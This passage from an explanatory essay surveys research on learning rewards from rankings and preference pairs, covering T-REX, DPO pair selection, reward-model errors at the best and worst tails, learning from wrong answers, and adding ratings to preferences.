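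In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied why learned rewards fail. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information all made the learned reward less accurate. Agents trained on a wrong reward moved into situations the training data did not cover, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. T-REX is particularly exposed to this problem because it is designed to go beyond the data.

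T-REX is less sensitive to errors in the ranking itself. On one robot task, its performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. When online workers compared videos of the Atari attempts, their labels were right for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Brown and colleagues mainly compared T-REX with imitation methods, which ignore rankings. Their results therefore show that ranked failures are useful, but not how much worse an agent would perform if only the best attempt were identified.

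Later work tried to do without human rankings. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gave a sufficient condition for outperforming a demonstrator and introduced D-REX, a method that generates its own bad examples. D-REX trains an agent to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing random noise to the agent's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this assumption may not hold in more complex tasks.

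### Several rewards from one set of rankings

As in Fishburn's example, full rankings can also show which preferences go together. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used them to teach a robot that people want different things. The robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The first holds fruit but is full, the second holds cooked meals, and the third holds toys. People disagree about which is best.

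Their method fits a Plackett-Luce mixture in which each group has its own weights for known features of the robot's movements. They used rankings of six movements, the fewest for which the theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia covers two groups. In simulations with 100 pairs of people who had different rewards, error fell with more rankings for the two-reward model but not for a single-reward model.

They then ran two studies with people. In one, 24 participants ranked attempts at a moon-landing game by a randomly assigned goal, either landing softly or staying in the air as long as possible. The algorithm was not given these goals. In the other, 26 people worked in pairs on the banana task. Both studies compared ways of choosing what to ask. In the landing game, 9 or 10 rankings of the most informative menus matched the results of 15 rankings of random menus. Neither study compared rankings with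 top choices, so the argument for using the lower ranks depends on the theorem.

The method also requires the number of groups to be known in advance, and Myers and colleagues warn that ranking may take too long when there are many. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) repeats the argument for using rankings instead of pairwise comparisons in robotics. Li and colleagues' MoPLEx has since applied the same theory to language models.

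### Learning from weak answers

Language models can extrapolate from poor examples too. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Meta's small model Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per response before they trained it on responses with two or three.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
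|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 (DPO) | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 (DPO) | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 (DPO) | 6.1 |

A model trained to prefer a response with three headings over one with two learned that more headings are better, even though both responses had fewer than it already wrote. It ended up turning nearly every word into a heading, because the ranking didn't indicate how many were enough.

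The gains in general quality were much smaller. Geng and colleagues took a standard preference dataset and removed the responses written by models about as good as Llama 3 or better. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. Its average rose to 64.5 after DPO on the remaining pairs, but fell to 56.1 when it was trained to imitate the preferred responses.

Another test separated the effect of the order from that of the texts. Training the model to prefer its own responses to a weaker model's raised its average score to 64.3, while reversing the order with the same texts lowered it to 63.2. On a larger scale, the researchers trained an 8B model to prefer a 3B model's responses to a 1.5B model's, and the 8B model matched Tülu 3, an open model that had learned from much stronger models' responses.

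These experiments require only pairwise comparisons. They show that knowing which of two poor answers is better can help a model learn, but none tests whether ranking five poor answers helps more than ranking two.

### Which response to reject

Every DPO training pair includes a rejected response, and developers often use the one a reward model scores lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this works badly when there are many responses per prompt. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one often produced a worse model with 200 responses per prompt than with five.

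The researchers then selected seven responses for each prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairs, starting from four different base models. Training usually worked best when the rejected response was the one two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, that is about the fifth worst of 200.

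Pairing it with the response two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than the usual method. Pairing two good responses, at one and two standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6 per cent.

Training on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses reduced the loss the most but did not produce the best model. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, perhaps because the two responses are too easy to tell apart. The exact rank of the rejected response seems not to matter much, though. As a shortcut, they recommend rejecting the lowest of five random responses, which under a normal distribution is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Pairing that response with the best of 400 gave a win rate of 49.1 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent in earlier research that used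 the usual method with only five responses.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They collected five responses to each of about 41,600 prompts and used a reward model to sort each set of responses into best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8B model, averaged over three training runs. The model scored 12.7 per cent before this training.

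| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the chosen response changed the result by 11 points, compared with 3 for the rejected response. The worst response worked best as the rejected one here, but it was the worst of only five, much like the one that Xiao and colleagues recommend.

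Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss writes a response with probability proportional to

(how often it is chosen / how often it is rejected)^(1/β) × its original probability

A response that is never chosen gets probability zero, no matter how often it is rejected. So replacing one terrible rejected response with another changes nothing if neither is ever chosen.

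In the last row of the table, the model's score doubled after training on the order of the two poorest responses, but it is unclear how much the order contributed. Many of the responses came from other models, and even the "low" ones may have been better than what this model wrote before training. Simply imitating them could therefore have raised the score, and no version of the model was trained that way for comparison.

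Geng and colleagues disagree with Pan and colleagues about how much the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters. Geng and colleagues found that the size of the gap matters most once the chosen response is roughly as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues found that widening the gap while holding the chosen response fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas using better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

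Both teams trained the same base model, so the difference in tests may explain part of the disagreement. AlpacaEval 2 measures open-ended conversation, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged scores over 11 benchmarks that included maths and factual knowledge. On grade-school maths problems, the models in the table above all scored between 78.6 and 80.8 per cent.

### Accuracy near the top or near the bottom

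A reward model can learn to distinguish excellent responses from good ones, or harmful responses from merely useless ones. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated which kind of mistake does more damage. In their simplified setting, the true quality of responses is spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Training multiplies a response's original probability by exp(score/β), as ideal RLHF would.

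With β = 0.1, we can work out what happens if the reward model scores half the responses in the exact reverse of their true order. The last column is not part of the original analysis but follows from the same assumptions.

| Reward model | Win rate against the original model | Responses from the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All scores correct | 90.0% | 1 in 12,800 |
| Best half in reverse order | 59.5% | 1 in 12,800 |
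| Worst half in reverse order | 89.8% | 1 in 235 |

Mixing up the order of the best responses sharply lowers the win rate. Mixing up the order of the worst ones lowers it by only 0.2 points, but the model then gives responses from the worst tenth about 55 times as often. A developer who wants excellent answers could ignore this increase, but not if the worst tenth includes instructions for making a weapon.

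Zhang and colleagues tested the first half of this argument by training models with rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a language model wrote for each prompt. The language model refined the rubrics by comparing two responses and adding criteria that distinguished them. The two responses came either from a good model or from a better, "great" one.

| Rubric refined with | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weak responses | Win rate after training |
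|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

(Ties count as errors, so accuracy below 50 per cent is not necessarily worse than guessing.)

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison. The great pair made the rubric less accurate on weak responses but more accurate on strong ones, and the trained model did better. The last row fits the theory less well, since the win rate rose while accuracy on strong responses fell. The same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so these results don't show what people would prefer.

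Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. In a simplified setting with one prompt, a response that scores below the current average generally does not become more likely. If two responses both score below the average, their order has little effect on how fast quality improves. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because training can otherwise get stuck on mediocre responses that the model already gives often.

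This may explain why the T-REX agents learned so much from poor examples. A new agent can barely play, so even bad demonstrations are mostly better than its own average, and it can learn from the differences among them. An expert player would learn very little from the same differences.

The reward model must still recognise bad responses as bad. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examined reward models that picked the best of many solutions to problems with checkable answers. Correct solutions had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, so a wrong solution could score highest. Picking from more solutions sometimes made the results worse. A top choice from a varied menu could help correct this error, because it ranks the winner above every wrong solution on the menu without identifying the worst.

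These results are consistent with Tang and Feng's experiments, in which including ranks below the second or third did not clearly improve performance on tests that count wins.

### When every option is bad

Sometimes a model has no good answer to give, so only its bad answers can be ranked. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn from wrong answers alone. One of their four tasks was to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, an answer of 8 is wrong, but less so than an answer of 11.

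The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, discarded the correct ones, and had language models judge which of the rest were less wrong. GPT-3.5 picked the less wrong of two answers only 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was higher when a model scored each answer and they kept only pairs with large differences in score. The best accuracy was about 71 per cent.

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 such pairs. In the best settings, averaged over the tasks, its remaining wrong answers became 9.0 per cent less wrong, and the share of correct answers rose by 7.0 per cent. The true gains are probably smaller, because each task had only about 40 to 60 test questions and these figures come from the most favourable of several methods. Still, this is the most direct evidence that the order among bad answers can teach a model something. It also suggests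 collecting only the clear distinctions, whereas a full ranking requires the unclear ones too.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether reward models can order harmful responses by how severely they violate a safety guideline. The model it proposes did this far more accurately than the other models tested, and was the only one trained on ordered pairs. Removing parts of the training data showed that this ability came mainly from examples of differing severity. Those examples were not the main source of its ability to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Most of the test pairs were produced by the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result shows that a model can learn an order of severity, but not that this order would match people's judgments.

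The severity of failures can also improve separately from their number. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI described training models to give the safest useful answer instead of simply refusing or complying. A language model graded the harm in their unsafe responses on four levels, from negligible to high. The new models' failures were less frequent and less severe, and a count of unsafe responses would have missed the drop in severity. But OpenAI changed its whole approach to safety training, so this result does not show that ranking harmful responses would have the same effect.

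None of these studies compares a model that learned the full order of harmful responses with one that learned only which responses were harmful. That comparison would require measuring how bad the rare failures are, which takes many more test prompts than measuring a win rate. If only one response in 1,000 is seriously harmful, a test with 805 questions would find fewer than one such response on average.

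### No distances and no line

Suppose two annotators both rank the responses to the tenant in the order A, B, C, D. The first would accept any of them except D, the threat. The second thinks only A is good enough to send. Their full rankings are identical, so a developer can't tell from the rankings when the chatbot should decline to answer.

More rankings would not establish a zero point, because the Plackett-Luce model recovers only relative strengths. Myers and colleagues note the same limit for each reward their method learns. With several rewards, each group's reward lacks a zero point.

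A single ranking also doesn't show how far apart the responses are in utility. Large gaps are hard to infer from how often answers conflict, because conflicts are rare. If the gap is 5, the worse response wins about one comparison in 150, and if it is 6, about one in 400. Telling these apart takes a great many comparisons, although the difference could matter if the worse response is dangerous.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add ratings to deal with this. They point out that the two responses in a pair may both be good, both be bad, or be one of each. A developer might want the model to imitate both in the first case and avoid both in the second, but DPO sees the same preference every time. One of their methods adds a second term to the DPO loss:

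loss = DPO loss + (rated gap − implied gap)² / (2V)

The rated gap is the difference between the two responses' ratings, and the implied gap is the difference between the scores DPO implies for them. V is larger when the ratings are less reliable. If the ratings are accurate, the guarantee does not worsen exponentially with the range of the rewards, unlike known guarantees for learning from preferences alone. This method and a related one had the highest win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, averaged over three base models, ahead of methods that used only preferences or only ratings.

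However, the loss uses only the difference between the ratings, so it treats two excellent responses rated 9 and 8 the same as two terrible ones rated 2 and 1. Distinguishing these cases would require using the ratings themselves.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also found that models trained on feedback about the strength of preferences were rated preferable to models trained on order alone. Developers can define a safety scale in words. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a grader five levels, where 1 is a refusal or harmless answer, 3 is partial help with a harmful request, and 5 is complete and usable instructions. With such a scale, developers can compare responses to different prompts and see when all the responses to a prompt are acceptable or none are.

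Ratings bring back the inconsistent scoring that led Ziegler and colleagues to drop them. A smaller addition would be for annotators to mark where the acceptable responses end in their ranking. With four responses, the mark has only five possible positions. InstructGPT's contractors similarly flagged harmful advice before ranking responses, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.
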